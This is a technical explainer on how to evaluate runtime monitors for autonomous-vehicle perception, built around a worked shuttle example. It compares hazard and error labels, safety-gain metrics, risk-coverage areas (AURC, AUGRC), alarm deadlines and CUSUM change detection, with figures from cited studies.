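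The second task is closer to the shuttle's. In the driving simulator CARLA, a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and the car brakes if its detector reports a pedestrian in a danger zone ahead. The monitor raises an alarm, which also stops the car, if the image has too little contrast or if the detector's bounding boxes appear implausibly from one frame to the next. Guerin and colleagues ran the scenario 53 times, for 220 frames each, with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and dead pixels.

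| What counts as bad | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frame with a detection error | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| An accident | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught 76% of the errors and seemed to lose little driving time when it was scored on frames. When it was scored on accidents, it prevented half of them but lost 80% of the driving time. The loss was so much larger because accident scoring counts what happens after each alarm: the car brakes, the run ends, and every remaining frame counts as lost. A single false alarm near the start therefore loses nearly the whole run, while frame scoring counts it as one lost frame in 220.

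Several assumptions affect these results:

- The car stops instantly, from one frame to the next. A real car needs time and distance, so it would probably have avoided fewer accidents.
- The car never drives on after stopping. A shuttle that could check the road and restart would lose less than 80% of its driving time.
- Every frame with a collision has the same reward of −1, whatever the speed of impact.
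- With perfect perception, the vehicle always behaves safely, so the measures leave out accidents that the planning software causes on its own.

The test was also small. Accidents occurred in about eight of the 53 runs (15%), and the monitor prevented about four. If the runs were independent, that result would be compatible with a true prevention rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%. Although the experiment is good evidence that the two scorings can disagree sharply, it does not reliably show how many accidents such a monitor would prevent.

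In the third experiment, a false alarm can cause harm directly. A drone that has lost its position must land in a city. A network labels each pixel of a camera image as building, road, tree and so on, and the software picks the safest circular landing site. The monitor checks each site again at full resolution and rejects it if it finds a road or building there. If no site is left, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. Guerin and colleagues left out availability cost because availability doesn't matter in an emergency.

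On 420 images, counting unsafe candidate sites gave a safety gain of 0.805 and a residual hazard of 0.195. Scoring the site the drone finally used gave 0.108 and 0.212. Because the scales differ, it is better to compare the share of the hazard that the monitor removed, which was 80% by the first scoring and 34% by the second. Rejecting a good site can leave the drone with a worse site or only the parachute, a harm that the first scoring leaves out, and in some images the safety gain was negative. A needless stop that gets the shuttle hit from behind would also lower the safety gain of the shuttle's monitor.

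### Any error or only a dangerous one

Later papers use the same three measures but not always the same label. Dario and colleagues tested three monitors, one of each of their types, on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first monitor checks the aircraft's position and angle, the second checks the image's brightness, color and detail, and the third checks the network's internal values. The network made an error on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images. The last two columns of the table show the published results converted into TPR and FPR.

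| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| Unfamiliar images | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Internal values | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

The monitors for operating conditions and unfamiliar images rejected wrong outputs hardly more often than right ones. This agrees with Guérin and colleagues' argument that unfamiliarity is a poor predictor of error. Dario and colleagues see the monitors as complementary because the safety gain from combining them is nearly the sum of their separate gains. This is weak evidence, because the same would be true of monitors that reject images at random. Dario and colleagues also say that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

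The measures need to be read together, because a monitor can reach a residual hazard of 0 by rejecting every image. The monitor for unfamiliar images did this on images with strong artificial noise. Its safety gain of 0.816 and availability cost of 0.184 add up to the share of images it rejected, which was 1.

"Hazard" in this study means any detection error, including a box around the right runway with an overlap just under 70%. A residual hazard of 0.105 means that the monitors accepted errors on 10.5% of images. The study does not test whether such errors would endanger a landing.

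*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) proposes a fuzzy monitor, which learns readable rules about when an object detector is unreliable, based on conditions such as weather, time of day and image contrast. The paper compares it with other monitors on recorded road images and scores them under both labels. A frame was bad under the error label if the detector missed any object, and under the hazard label only if it missed a stopped car ahead.

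Safety gain and availability cost add up to the share of images with an alarm. Dividing safety gain by this sum gives the precision:

| Monitor | Images with an alarm | Precision, any missed object | Precision, missed stopped car ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 43–44% | 46% | 0.4% |
| Naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier | 39% | 47% | 0.6% |
| Fuzzy monitor | 3% | 55% | 0% |

Each monitor alarmed on about the same share of images in both tests, as it should if only the labels changed. Yet the fuzzy monitor went from the best precision in the table to no correct alarms at all. (A neural-network monitor alarmed on 8% of images in one test and 77% in the other, so its two results are not comparable.)

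Salvi and colleagues conclude that their monitor can enhance safety without reducing availability much, but a safety gain of 0 does not support the claim about safety. They attribute the result to having already excluded the conditions in which the detector is unreliable, which left little to gain. Their test was also too small to show whether the monitor improves safety. Only about a dozen of roughly 2,300 images (about 0.5%) were hazardous, and a monitor that alarms on 3% of images at random would most likely miss all of them. The results also call for caution because safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor, but under the hazard label the totals range from 0.0038 to 0.0057.

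Even their hazard label is stricter than their own driving scenario warrants. The label counts missing a car in a single image as harmful, but in the scenario, the software keeps tracking a car until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, and a crash follows only after five more misses.

### Weighting errors by their effect on driving

A team can give each error a weight w that measures how much it matters, rather than only labeling frames good or bad. Safety gain is then the sum of w over all bad frames with an alarm, divided by the number of frames. The weights can come from the planner's response or from reachability analysis.

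To weight errors by the planner's response, the team runs the planning software twice, once with the detector's output and once with the true positions of all objects. The further the two planned paths diverge, the higher the weight. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, mention a measure of this kind by Philion and others, but object that it does not express an individual error as a physical quantity. Faults in the planner also distort the weights. If a planner ignored pedestrians, a missed pedestrian would not change its path, and the error would have a weight of zero.

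Kaul and colleagues use reachability to weight errors without running a planner. For each error, they compute the areas that the vehicle and the object could each reach within five seconds, given limits on how hard they can accelerate, brake and swerve. The error has no weight if the areas never overlap. Otherwise, its weight is the effort needed to avoid a collision.

For a missed object, this effort is the hardest braking required at any moment while the detector misses it. For an object moving at constant speed, the required braking is

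a = v² / (2 × (d − v × t))

where v is the closing speed, d is the distance and t is the reaction time, which Kaul and colleagues set at 0.3 seconds. Suppose the shuttle's detector misses a pedestrian standing in its path. At 10 m/s, the required braking rises as the shuttle gets closer:

| Distance to the pedestrian | Required braking | Severity on Kaul and colleagues' scale |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 1.9 m/s² | safe |
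| 25 m | 2.3 m/s² | moderate |
| 15 m | 4.2 m/s² | critical |
| 10 m | 7.1 m/s² | imminent |

A detection that corresponds to no real object needs a different weight, because the harm it causes is needless braking. Kaul and colleagues multiply the average braking the detection requires by how long it lasts. In one recording, a phantom object about 20 metres ahead persisted for 19 seconds and added up to 7.2 m/s of lost speed. A measure that scores each frame separately would miss most of this loss, because each frame required only moderate braking.

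The study applied the weights to three perception systems on two large driving datasets. Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below its thresholds for criticality. An evaluation that counts all errors equally would therefore mostly measure errors that hardly matter. The study scored detectors, but a team could use the same weights to score a monitor's alarms.

The number of critical errors depends heavily on how the reachable areas are drawn. Kaul and colleagues' method ignores lanes and road edges, so it filters out only 2% of missed objects. In one of the two collections, about 90% of the missed cars it rated critical were off the vehicle's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. When they predicted a single path for each vehicle and checked whether those paths led to a collision, the number of missed objects rated critical or worse fell from 2,946 to 47. But this stricter check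 can overlook collisions that would happen if someone changed course. They recommend using the weights to find errors worth a closer look, not to certify that a system is safe.

### Do hazard labels fit only one vehicle?

Hazard labels make results harder to transfer. If a car approaches the pedestrian at 20 m/s instead of the shuttle's 10 m/s, the required braking at 25 metres rises from 2.3 to 10.5 m/s², which exceeds the 10 m/s² that Kaul and colleagues take as the limit of emergency braking. Missing the pedestrian would be a moderate error for the shuttle, but the car could not avoid a collision by braking alone. A different planner could also change the result, for example by slowing down near parked cars. Two teams that use different hazard labels may therefore be unable to compare their monitors.

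Ferreira and colleagues see this as an obstacle to progress. They note that researchers choose test data and measures to suit their own use cases, and call for a common benchmark. Guerin and colleagues accept that their results hold only for one perception model and one area of use, and doubt that an evaluation independent of both is realistic for safety-critical systems. The positions are compatible because Ferreira and colleagues want the benchmark to include several kinds of vehicle and task. A shared set of vehicles and driving scenarios would make results comparable without requiring researchers to treat all errors as equally dangerous.

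The objection also applies, to a lesser degree, to the error label. Different perception models make different errors, so a frame that is bad for one may be good for another. Only the unfamiliarity label is independent of the model, because it doesn't record whether the model is wrong. A result that transfers easily between models is of little use to the shuttle's passengers if it doesn't show whether the monitor catches the model's errors.

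Monitor developers complain instead that the hazard label counts an alarm as false even when the monitor has correctly noticed that the detector missed a man on the pavement. That seems unfair, because the monitor's job is to judge perception and it may not know where the shuttle is about to drive. But the passengers still experience a needless stop. If the monitor can't tell harmless errors from dangerous ones, the team can combine its alarm with the planned path before triggering the fallback, and evaluate the combination.

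Much of the loss in comparability is avoidable. If a team publishes the time of each alarm along with the true positions and speeds of nearby objects, others can relabel the frames for their own vehicle without running the monitor again. This works for open-loop recordings with labels based on reachability, because those labels depend on only a few figures about the vehicle, but not for accidents in a closed-loop test, where a different vehicle would have produced different frames.

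A harder problem is that hazard labels mark very few frames as bad, only about a dozen in Salvi and colleagues' test. Error labels provide many more examples, so they are better for developing a monitor and finding which kinds of failure it misses. But a high TPR on all errors is evidence of safety only if the monitor catches dangerous errors at least as often as harmless ones. Checking this requires a separate set of dangerous errors, collected deliberately if necessary.

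## Risk-coverage curves

AUROC measures how well a monitor ranks frames, but not how many errors the perception model makes or how many remain after the monitor rejects some outputs. A risk-coverage curve shows both. It comes from research on selective prediction, in which a model may withhold an answer when it is unsure. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied this 60-year-old idea to deep networks. Its examples include a self-driving car that hands control to its driver when it cannot rely on its own output.

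### Building the curve

To draw the curve, a team sorts the recorded frames by monitor score, rejects the most suspicious frame, then the next, and so on. After each rejection it plots the error that remains against coverage, the share of outputs the monitor accepts. There are two ways to express the remaining error:

selective risk = accepted errors / accepted frames

generalized risk = accepted errors / all frames

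Suppose a detector makes errors on 50 of 1,000 frames, and the monitor rejects 100 frames, including 40 of those 50. The monitor accepts the other 900, so coverage is 0.90. Ten frames with errors remain, which gives a selective risk of 10/900, or 1.1%, and a generalized risk of 10/1,000, or 1.0%. The table adds other thresholds for the same hypothetical monitor.

| Frames rejected | Errors among them | Coverage | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
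|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 50 | 30 | 0.95 | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 40 | 0.90 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 500 | 48 | 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 990 | 49 | 0.01 | 10.0% | 0.1% |

Selective risk is the chance that an accepted output is wrong. Generalized risk is the chance that a frame contains an error and the monitor accepts it, which equals the simplest form of the residual hazard. The two risks are nearly equal at high coverage. They differ by a factor of 100 in the last row because the monitor accepts only ten frames, and one of them has a wrong output that the monitor ranks among the most reliable.

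### One number for the whole curve

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all coverages, and lower is better. Even a perfect monitor cannot bring it to zero if the model makes errors, because full coverage includes them. With 50 errors in 1,000 frames, the best possible ranking gives an AURC of about 0.0013. Excess AURC is the AURC minus this minimum. It was intended to measure only how well the monitor ranks frames, but later work found that it still depends on the model's accuracy.

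Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, show that AURC is an average over all frames in which each error has the weight

weight = −ln(1 − G)

where G is the share of frames that the monitor trusts no more than this one. The weight grows without limit as G approaches 1. In the example with 1,000 frames, an error on the most trusted frame adds about 0.0075 to the AURC. That is nearly six times the minimum for all 50 errors together, and 11 times what an error in the middle of the ranking adds.

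Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object to this weighting in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* and propose the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). AUGRC averages generalized risk instead of selective risk, so the weight of an error is G.

| Share of frames the monitor trusts no more than the error (G) | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
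|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 0.99 |

Traub and colleagues found that the weighting reversed a comparison on the CIFAR-10 photographs. One method had both the more accurate classifier and the better ranking, yet the other method had the better AURC. A handful of very confident errors, out of 446, caused the reversal. The images behind such errors were mostly ambiguous or wrongly labeled, so a few labeling mistakes can decide which method has the better AURC.

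Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, train language models to lower their AURC. They call its heavier emphasis on confident answers sensible because those answers stay in the accepted set longest as the threshold tightens. But AUGRC already accounts for this, since G is the share of coverages at which the monitor accepts the error. AURC gives confident errors extra weight because it divides by the number of accepted frames, which is tiny at the left end of the curve. A shuttle that accepts 99% of its frames never operates there, and at its threshold every accepted error counts the same.

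Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Empirical Optimal Risk to Quantify Model Trustworthiness for Failure Detection*, also consider very low coverages irrelevant to real applications. They measure the excess area only where coverage is at least the model's accuracy. When the two are equal, a perfect monitor would have rejected every error and nothing else. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, one network had an excess AURC of 0.025 while three others had about 0.042, but over the restricted range all four were between 0.0064 and 0.0066.

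The restricted range would be far too narrow for the shuttle. With 25 bad frames in 100 hours, the range would end at 25 rejected frames, but the monitor rejects about 36,000. A team would do better to set the range by the number of rejections it can tolerate.

### What the curve adds to AUROC

AUGRC has an exact relationship with AUROC and the model's accuracy, written acc:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ × (1 − acc)²

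The first term is the part of the AUGRC due to imperfect ranking, and the second is the part that would remain with perfect ranking. A detector with 5% errors and an AUROC of 0.95 has an AUGRC of 0.0036. One with 10% errors and an AUROC of 0.97 has an AUGRC of 0.0077, so its better ranking does not make up for the extra errors.

Ranking by AUROC alone would put the weaker detector first. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*. They took a network's results on 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and changed some of its least confident right answers to wrong ones, leaving everything else the same.

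| Right answers made wrong | Accuracy | AUROC (higher is better) | AURC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 0.937 | 0.00438 |
| 20 | 95.1% | 0.942 | 0.00439 |
| 100 | 94.3% | 0.958 | 0.00456 |
| 300 | 92.3% | 0.981 | 0.00605 |

The damaged networks are no better at any coverage, but their AUROC rises because the added errors are easy to spot. AURC ranks the four versions correctly. This matters whenever using the monitor also means changing the model, for example when a monitoring method requires retraining that makes the detector slightly worse.

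The advantage disappears if several monitors watch the same unchanged detector, because accuracy is then a constant in the formula and AUGRC ranks the monitors exactly as AUROC does. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of selective prediction for rare diseases, notes this and therefore does not count AUGRC as independent evidence.

Monitors X and Y from the section on AUROC have the same AUROC, so on the same detector they also have the same AUGRC. Their AURCs differ, but rank them in the wrong order for the shuttle. If errors are rare, AURC is about 0.31 times the error rate for X and 0.23 times for Y, where lower is better. Y gets the lower value because it leaves fewer errors among the most trusted frames, but at a coverage of about 0.99, X catches far more errors. The risk-coverage curve shows this difference, which neither area shows. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports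 a similar case in an experiment, where a method that was better at coverages of 50–70% but worse at 80% still got a favorable area.

### How the rankings changed in two benchmarks

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, used AURC to compare methods that different research communities had each tested in their own way. They trained image classifiers on six collections: wildlife photographs, tissue samples, house numbers and three sets of everyday objects and animals. They tested the classifiers on similar images and on images that differed from the training data in several ways, including blur or noise, new varieties of a known class and entirely new classes. They compared 12 confidence scores on a conventional network and 9 on a vision transformer, a newer type of network.

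Across this range, no method from the literature beat the simplest one, Hendrycks and Gimpel's probability baseline, either taken directly or averaged over several runs with random parts of the network switched off. Methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs did best only when the new images were of a completely different kind. One learned score cut the AURC on tissue samples from 0.010 to 0.004, but did worse than the baseline on changed samples (0.218 against 0.143).

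Some rankings depended on the measure. ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate how likely the classifier is to be right, had a better AUROC than the averaged baseline on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But averaging also made the classifier more accurate, and the baseline had the better AURC on both datasets (0.0052 against 0.0053 on CIFAR-10, and 0.067 against 0.073 on CIFAR-100). The CIFAR-10 gap is very small, so CIFAR-100 is the more convincing example.

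Jaeger and colleagues also found that in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, many of the transformer's probabilities rounded to exactly 1. Those probabilities could no longer be ranked against each other, which lowered the transformer's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.949 to 0.859.

Traub and colleagues reran the benchmark with 13 scores, using AUGRC instead of AURC. The three best methods changed on five of the six collections. Chance is unlikely to explain the change, because the ranking was stable under either measure across 500 random resamples of each test set. The result shows that the choice of area matters in practice, but not which area is right. The case for one over the other has to rest on the argument about weights. Neither benchmark used driving data or a moving system.

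In driving research, *Observability-Aligned Evidential Masked Pretraining for Reliable VRU Motion Prediction* (2026) reports AURC for networks that predict how pedestrians and other vulnerable road users will move. On unfamiliar data, the full method lowered AURC from 0.0681 to 0.0656 after fine-tuning, while the correlation between uncertainty and error rose only from 0.44 to 0.45. AURC depends on both prediction accuracy and how well uncertainty ranks the errors, so the gain may come mostly from better predictions. AURC also averages over all coverages, so it can't be used to determine whether the gain occurs at coverages a vehicle could use.

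### Choosing a threshold from a risk limit

The curve is most useful for choosing an operating point. A team that wants at most 2% errors among accepted outputs could choose the highest coverage that keeps selective risk within that limit. Geifman and El-Yaniv prefer such a limit to assigning a penalty to each error and each rejection, because meaningful penalties are hard to set for events such as disengaging an autopilot.

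Reading the threshold straight off the curve is too optimistic, because the recorded frames may have contained few errors by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore compute an upper bound b on the true error rate. If the monitor accepted n frames with k errors among them, b is the error rate that solves

probability of k or fewer errors in n frames = δ

where δ is the risk of being wrong that the team will accept. With 10 errors in 900 frames and δ = 5%, b is 1.9%. A detector with a true error rate of 1.9% would do this well in only one sample out of 20.

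Trying several thresholds requires a further correction, because each attempt is another chance to get a low error rate by luck. The algorithm searches by repeatedly halving the range, which takes ten steps for 1,000 frames, so it divides δ by ten. This raises the bound to 2.4%. A team with a limit of 2% would have to reject more frames or collect more data, even though the error rate it observed was 1.1%.

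On CIFAR-10, Geifman and El-Yaniv set a limit of 1% with δ = 0.1%. Their classifier was wrong on about 6.5% of all images. With the limit, it accepted 79% of the test images and was wrong on 0.9% of those. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, coverage was only 21% even with a limit of 2%. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies the same algorithm to molecule identification and reports the coverage reached at each limit. For autonomous vehicles, *Beyond Confidence* (2025) builds abstention into the perception system itself using conformal prediction, a related family of methods with statistical guarantees.

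All these guarantees assume that the recorded frames are independent draws from the conditions in which the system will operate. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested this assumption on driving data. They trained sets of four networks to find cars in laser-scanner data from KITTI and nuScenes, two public driving datasets. Their system rejects a detected box if the networks' estimates of its position and size differ too much, or if their confidence scores for it containing a car are low. The limit applies to the share of accepted boxes in a frame that are wrong, averaged over frames.

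The first obstacle was the amount of data. Even if no errors occur at all, showing that the error rate is below a limit α takes at least

n = ln(δ) / ln(1 − α)

independent samples. For α = 1% and δ = 5%, that is 299. Patel and Jung tested their thresholds at half that δ, which raises the number to 368. The nuScenes collection has thousands of frames, but they come from scenes about 20 seconds long and lie half a second apart, so neighboring frames show the same cars from almost the same position. Counted in whole scenes, there were 67 for the test, of which only 9 to 12 were in rain. KITTI provided about 20 drives. Neither collection could have shown that the 1% limit was met, however good the detector was.

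Patel and Jung also ran the analysis as if frames were independent, so its confidence levels are unreliable, but its estimates are still useful. Thresholds that met the 1% limit after a change of conditions accepted at most 29% of the correct boxes, and each correct box rejected leaves a real car out of the planner's input.

When a threshold chosen in clear weather for a looser limit of 10% was applied in rain, the average share of wrong boxes rose from 9% to 17%. AUROC did not reveal the problem, as it rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856. The rainy scenes also differed in location and traffic, so rain may not be the only cause.

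A limit of this kind doesn't account for missed objects. If a detector overlooks a car, there is no box to accept or reject, so the error never enters the calculation. On nuScenes, the boxes matched only 40% of the cars that human annotators had marked, though some of those cars were distant or barely visible. A risk calculated over boxes would likewise omit any pedestrian the shuttle fails to detect. To include such misses, the shuttle's team would have to accept or reject whole frames, and count a frame as an error if the detector missed a pedestrian in it.

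### What coverage leaves out when the vehicle is moving

A risk-coverage curve discards the order of frames in time because it sorts them by score. At a coverage of 0.90, the shuttle's monitor rejects 3,600 frames an hour, and the curve has the same point whether these are a single six-minute stretch or one frame in every ten throughout the hour. The single stretch causes one long stop. The effect of the scattered rejections depends on the fallback. The shuttle barely moves if every rejected frame triggers braking to a stop, but passengers notice no difference if the software can carry on for a tenth of a second with the previous frame's output.

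A risk-coverage curve also discards the order of the accepted errors. Ten errors in 900 accepted frames could be ten isolated misses, which object tracking would bridge, or one pedestrian missed for a full second, during which the shuttle travels ten metres.

The curve also treats a rejected frame as harmless. Selective risk leaves rejected frames out of the calculation, and generalized risk counts them as zero. This is reasonable for a medical image that a radiologist can review the same afternoon. But the shuttle is still moving when its monitor rejects a frame, and the braking that follows can itself cause harm. Ding and colleagues describe rejection as usually burdensome, whether it calls in a larger model, a human expert or more conservative control, and they regard coverage as a measure of that burden. But coverage counts every rejection equally. It doesn't separate the 40 errors rejected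 in the first example from the 60 good frames rejected with them, although only the 60 good frames count toward lost availability.

The curve also does not depend on when a rejection comes. In a hazard episode of 25 frames, a monitor that rejects the first 20 and one that rejects the last 20 contribute equally to coverage and to both kinds of risk. But the second monitor's alarm comes half a second later, when the shuttle is five metres closer to the pedestrian.

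## Detection latency and the last useful moment for an alarm

Detection latency is the time from the start of a perception failure to the first alarm. The longest latency that still lets the vehicle brake in time depends on its distance to the obstacle, its speed and how hard it can brake.

### The shuttle's deadline

Suppose a pedestrian comes into view 25 metres ahead of the shuttle, and the detector misses her from the first frame on. The shuttle is moving at 10 m/s. Braking at 5 m/s², it needs 10 metres to stop, and it covers another 3 metres in the 0.3 seconds between the alarm and the moment the brakes take hold. That leaves 12 metres, so the alarm has to come within 1.2 seconds. In general,

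latest useful alarm = d / v − r − v / (2a)

where d is the distance at which the obstacle comes into view, v is the speed, r is the reaction time and a is the braking. For the shuttle this is 2.5 − 0.3 − 1.0 = 1.2 seconds.

The shuttle's rate of ten frames a second is also typical for each sensor in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, according to *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024). At this rate, frame 1 comes at 0 seconds and frame 13 at 1.2 seconds.

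| First alarm | Distance to the pedestrian | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | 25 m | stops 12 m short |
| Frame 6 | 20 m | stops 7 m short |
| Frame 12 | 14 m | stops 1 m short |
| Frame 13 | 13 m | stops with nothing to spare |
| Frame 14 | 12 m | hits her at 3.2 m/s |
| Frame 16 | 10 m | hits her at 5.5 m/s |
| Frame 20 | 6 m | hits her at 8.4 m/s |

An early monitor alarms only on frames 1–12 of the episode, and a late monitor only on frames 14–25. Both alarm on 12 of the 25 bad frames, a TPR of 48%. If their scores are the same numbers in a different order, their AUROC and risk-coverage curves are also identical. But the early monitor prevents the collision, while with the late monitor the shuttle hits the pedestrian at 3.2 m/s.

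This assumes that the fallback stays engaged once it starts. If the software released the brakes as soon as the early monitor's alarm ended, the shuttle would still be moving at 5.5 m/s with 15 metres to go.

The timely detection share is the share of hazard episodes in which the alarm comes early enough for the fallback to prevent the harm. On episodes like this one, it is 100% for the early monitor and 0% for the late one. The TPR only loosely limits this share. At the shuttle's TPR of 80%, the share could be 100% if the monitor alarms on 20 of the 25 frames in every episode, since the first alarm then comes by frame 6. It could be as low as 62% if the monitor alarms on every frame of some episodes and only on frames 14–25 of the others.

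If the team limits braking to 2.5 m/s² to protect standing passengers, the shuttle needs 20 metres to stop and the deadline for the alarm shrinks to 0.2 seconds. A monitor that alarms only on the last 20 of the 25 frames would then always be too late.

The deadline for a useful alarm varies by episode. At the original braking rate, a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars 15 metres ahead leaves 0.2 seconds for the alarm, and one who steps out less than 13 metres ahead leaves none. No monitor can prevent the second collision, so a team should report how many of its test episodes are like it. These episodes belong in an estimate of how many collisions the monitor prevents, but they don't help in choosing between monitors.

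A simple partial remedy is to count only the bad frames up to the deadline. Predictive maintenance has used a similar idea for years. *Two Birds with One Network* (2018), on forecasting equipment failures, sets aside a "filter window" just before each failure because a prediction made there comes too late to act on. If only frames 1–13 count, the early monitor has a TPR of 92% and the late one has 0%. But a monitor that first alarms on frame 13 has a TPR of only 8%, although it also prevents the collision.

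### The fault-tolerant time interval

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electronics in road vehicles, defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. For the shuttle, this interval is 2.5 seconds, and detection and reaction together have to fit into it.

Subtracting the reaction time from 2.5 seconds gives the wrong deadline when the reaction is braking. If the reaction ends when the shuttle stops, it takes 2.3 seconds, which leaves only 0.2 seconds for detection. If it ends when the brakes take hold, it takes 0.3 seconds, which leaves 2.2 seconds, but the shuttle then hits the pedestrian at full speed. The correct deadline is 1.2 seconds, between these two figures, because a braking shuttle takes longer than 2.5 seconds to cover the 25 metres.

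The interval applies here only by analogy, because ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. A detector that works as designed but still misses a pedestrian falls under a companion standard, ISO 21448.

### Waiting for more evidence

A monitor can always meet the deadline by alarming more often. One that alarms at random on 1% of frames raises an alarm by frame 13 in 12% of episodes, and one that alarms on 10% of frames does so in 75% of episodes. The share of timely detections therefore means little without the number of false alarms.

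Waiting for more frames makes an alarm more reliable but delays it. One suspicious frame may be a reflection. Five in a row are more likely to be a real failure, but by the fifth the shuttle has moved four metres. Statisticians have studied this trade-off since the 1950s under the name quickest change detection. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) describes the aim as detecting a change as fast as possible while keeping the risk of a false detection tolerable.

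The best-known method is CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. For each frame, it computes how much more likely the score s is among bad frames than among good ones:

evidence = ln(probability of s if bad / probability of s if good)

The unit is the nat, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds of a failure by about 2.7. CUSUM adds up the evidence and resets the sum to zero whenever it would turn negative:

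new sum = max(0, old sum + evidence)

It raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold h. The reset keeps hours of normal driving from building up a large negative sum that a new failure would first have to cancel.

The shuttle's monitor can supply the evidence. With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%, a frame above the monitor's threshold adds ln(0.80/0.01), or 4.4 nats, to the sum, and a frame below it adds ln(0.20/0.99), or −1.6 nats. A single false alarm raises the sum from zero to 4.4, and three frames below the threshold bring it back to zero. The sequence above, above, below, above, above takes the sum to 4.4, 8.8, 7.2, 11.5 and 15.9.

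The threshold controls false alarms. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives the rule that the average time to a false alarm is at least e^h frames. To have at most one false alarm per 100 hours, or 3.6 million frames, h must be ln(3,600,000), which is about 15.1. The expected delay is then roughly

delay in frames = ln(average frames to a false alarm) / information per frame

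where the information per frame is the average evidence from a bad frame (the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two score distributions).

For an average delay of 12 frames, which stops the shuttle a metre short of the pedestrian, the monitor needs 15.1/12, or about 1.26, nats per frame. Each bad frame then has to multiply the odds of a failure by about 3.5.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, explains that the formula gives a lower bound on the delay of any detector that uses only past and present observations. CUSUM reaches this bound as false alarms become very rare. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) adds that CUSUM is exactly optimal at any limit on false alarms if the goal is to minimize the worst-case average delay.

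Detection delay grows with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, so making false alarms much rarer adds little delay. Going from one per 100 hours to one per 1,000 hours requires another 2.3 nats of evidence, which at 1.26 nats per frame delays the alarm by about two frames.

The formula describes averages, however, and a monitor with an average delay of 12 frames will be late in many episodes. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, as in the first section, collecting 15.1 nats within 12 frames in 95% of episodes requires about 2.3 nats per frame instead of 1.26. The average time to a false alarm is more informative than the average delay. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that the time to a false alarm approximately follows an exponential distribution, which its average fully determines. With an average of 100 hours, the chance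 of at least one false alarm in a ten-hour day is about 10%.

### Neighboring frames are not independent

By this calculation, the shuttle's monitor supplies 3.2 nats per bad frame, so it raises an alarm after about five frames on average, well before the deadline, with no more than one false alarm per 100 hours. When it evaluates each frame separately, it raises 36,000 false alarms per 100 hours.

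The improvement depends on the frames being independent, given whether each is good or bad, and that is rarely true on the road. Under this assumption, four false alarms almost never occur close together. But if a raindrop on the lens causes a false alarm on one frame, it will probably cause one on the next frame too. If the 36,000 frames come in runs of 20, there are 1,800 runs, and nearly every one pushes the sum over the threshold.

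Correlation among bad frames also causes misses. The pedestrian in the winter coat looks much the same in all 25 frames. If the monitor's score is low on the first frame because the detector is confidently wrong, the score will probably stay low. An 80% TPR may then mean that the monitor alarms on every frame in 80% of episodes and on no frames in the other 20%, where waiting longer doesn't help.

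As an extreme case of correlated frames, suppose each score repeats for five frames. The 100 hours contain 720,000 independent observations, and the threshold falls slightly, to 13.5 nats. At 3.2 nats per observation, the monitor needs 4.2 observations, or 21 frames, so the alarm comes too late. Doubling the camera's frame rate would not help much, because consecutive frames would be even more alike.

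With dependent data, the important quantity is how much new information each frame adds to the earlier ones. *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) studies sequences in which each state depends on the one before, where the delay also shrinks as an information number of this kind grows. Correlation can also help, because a sudden jump in a normally steady score is strong evidence, but only a rule that compares neighboring frames can use it. A team should therefore measure false alarms and delay on long stretches of continuous driving rather than calculate them from single-frame rates.

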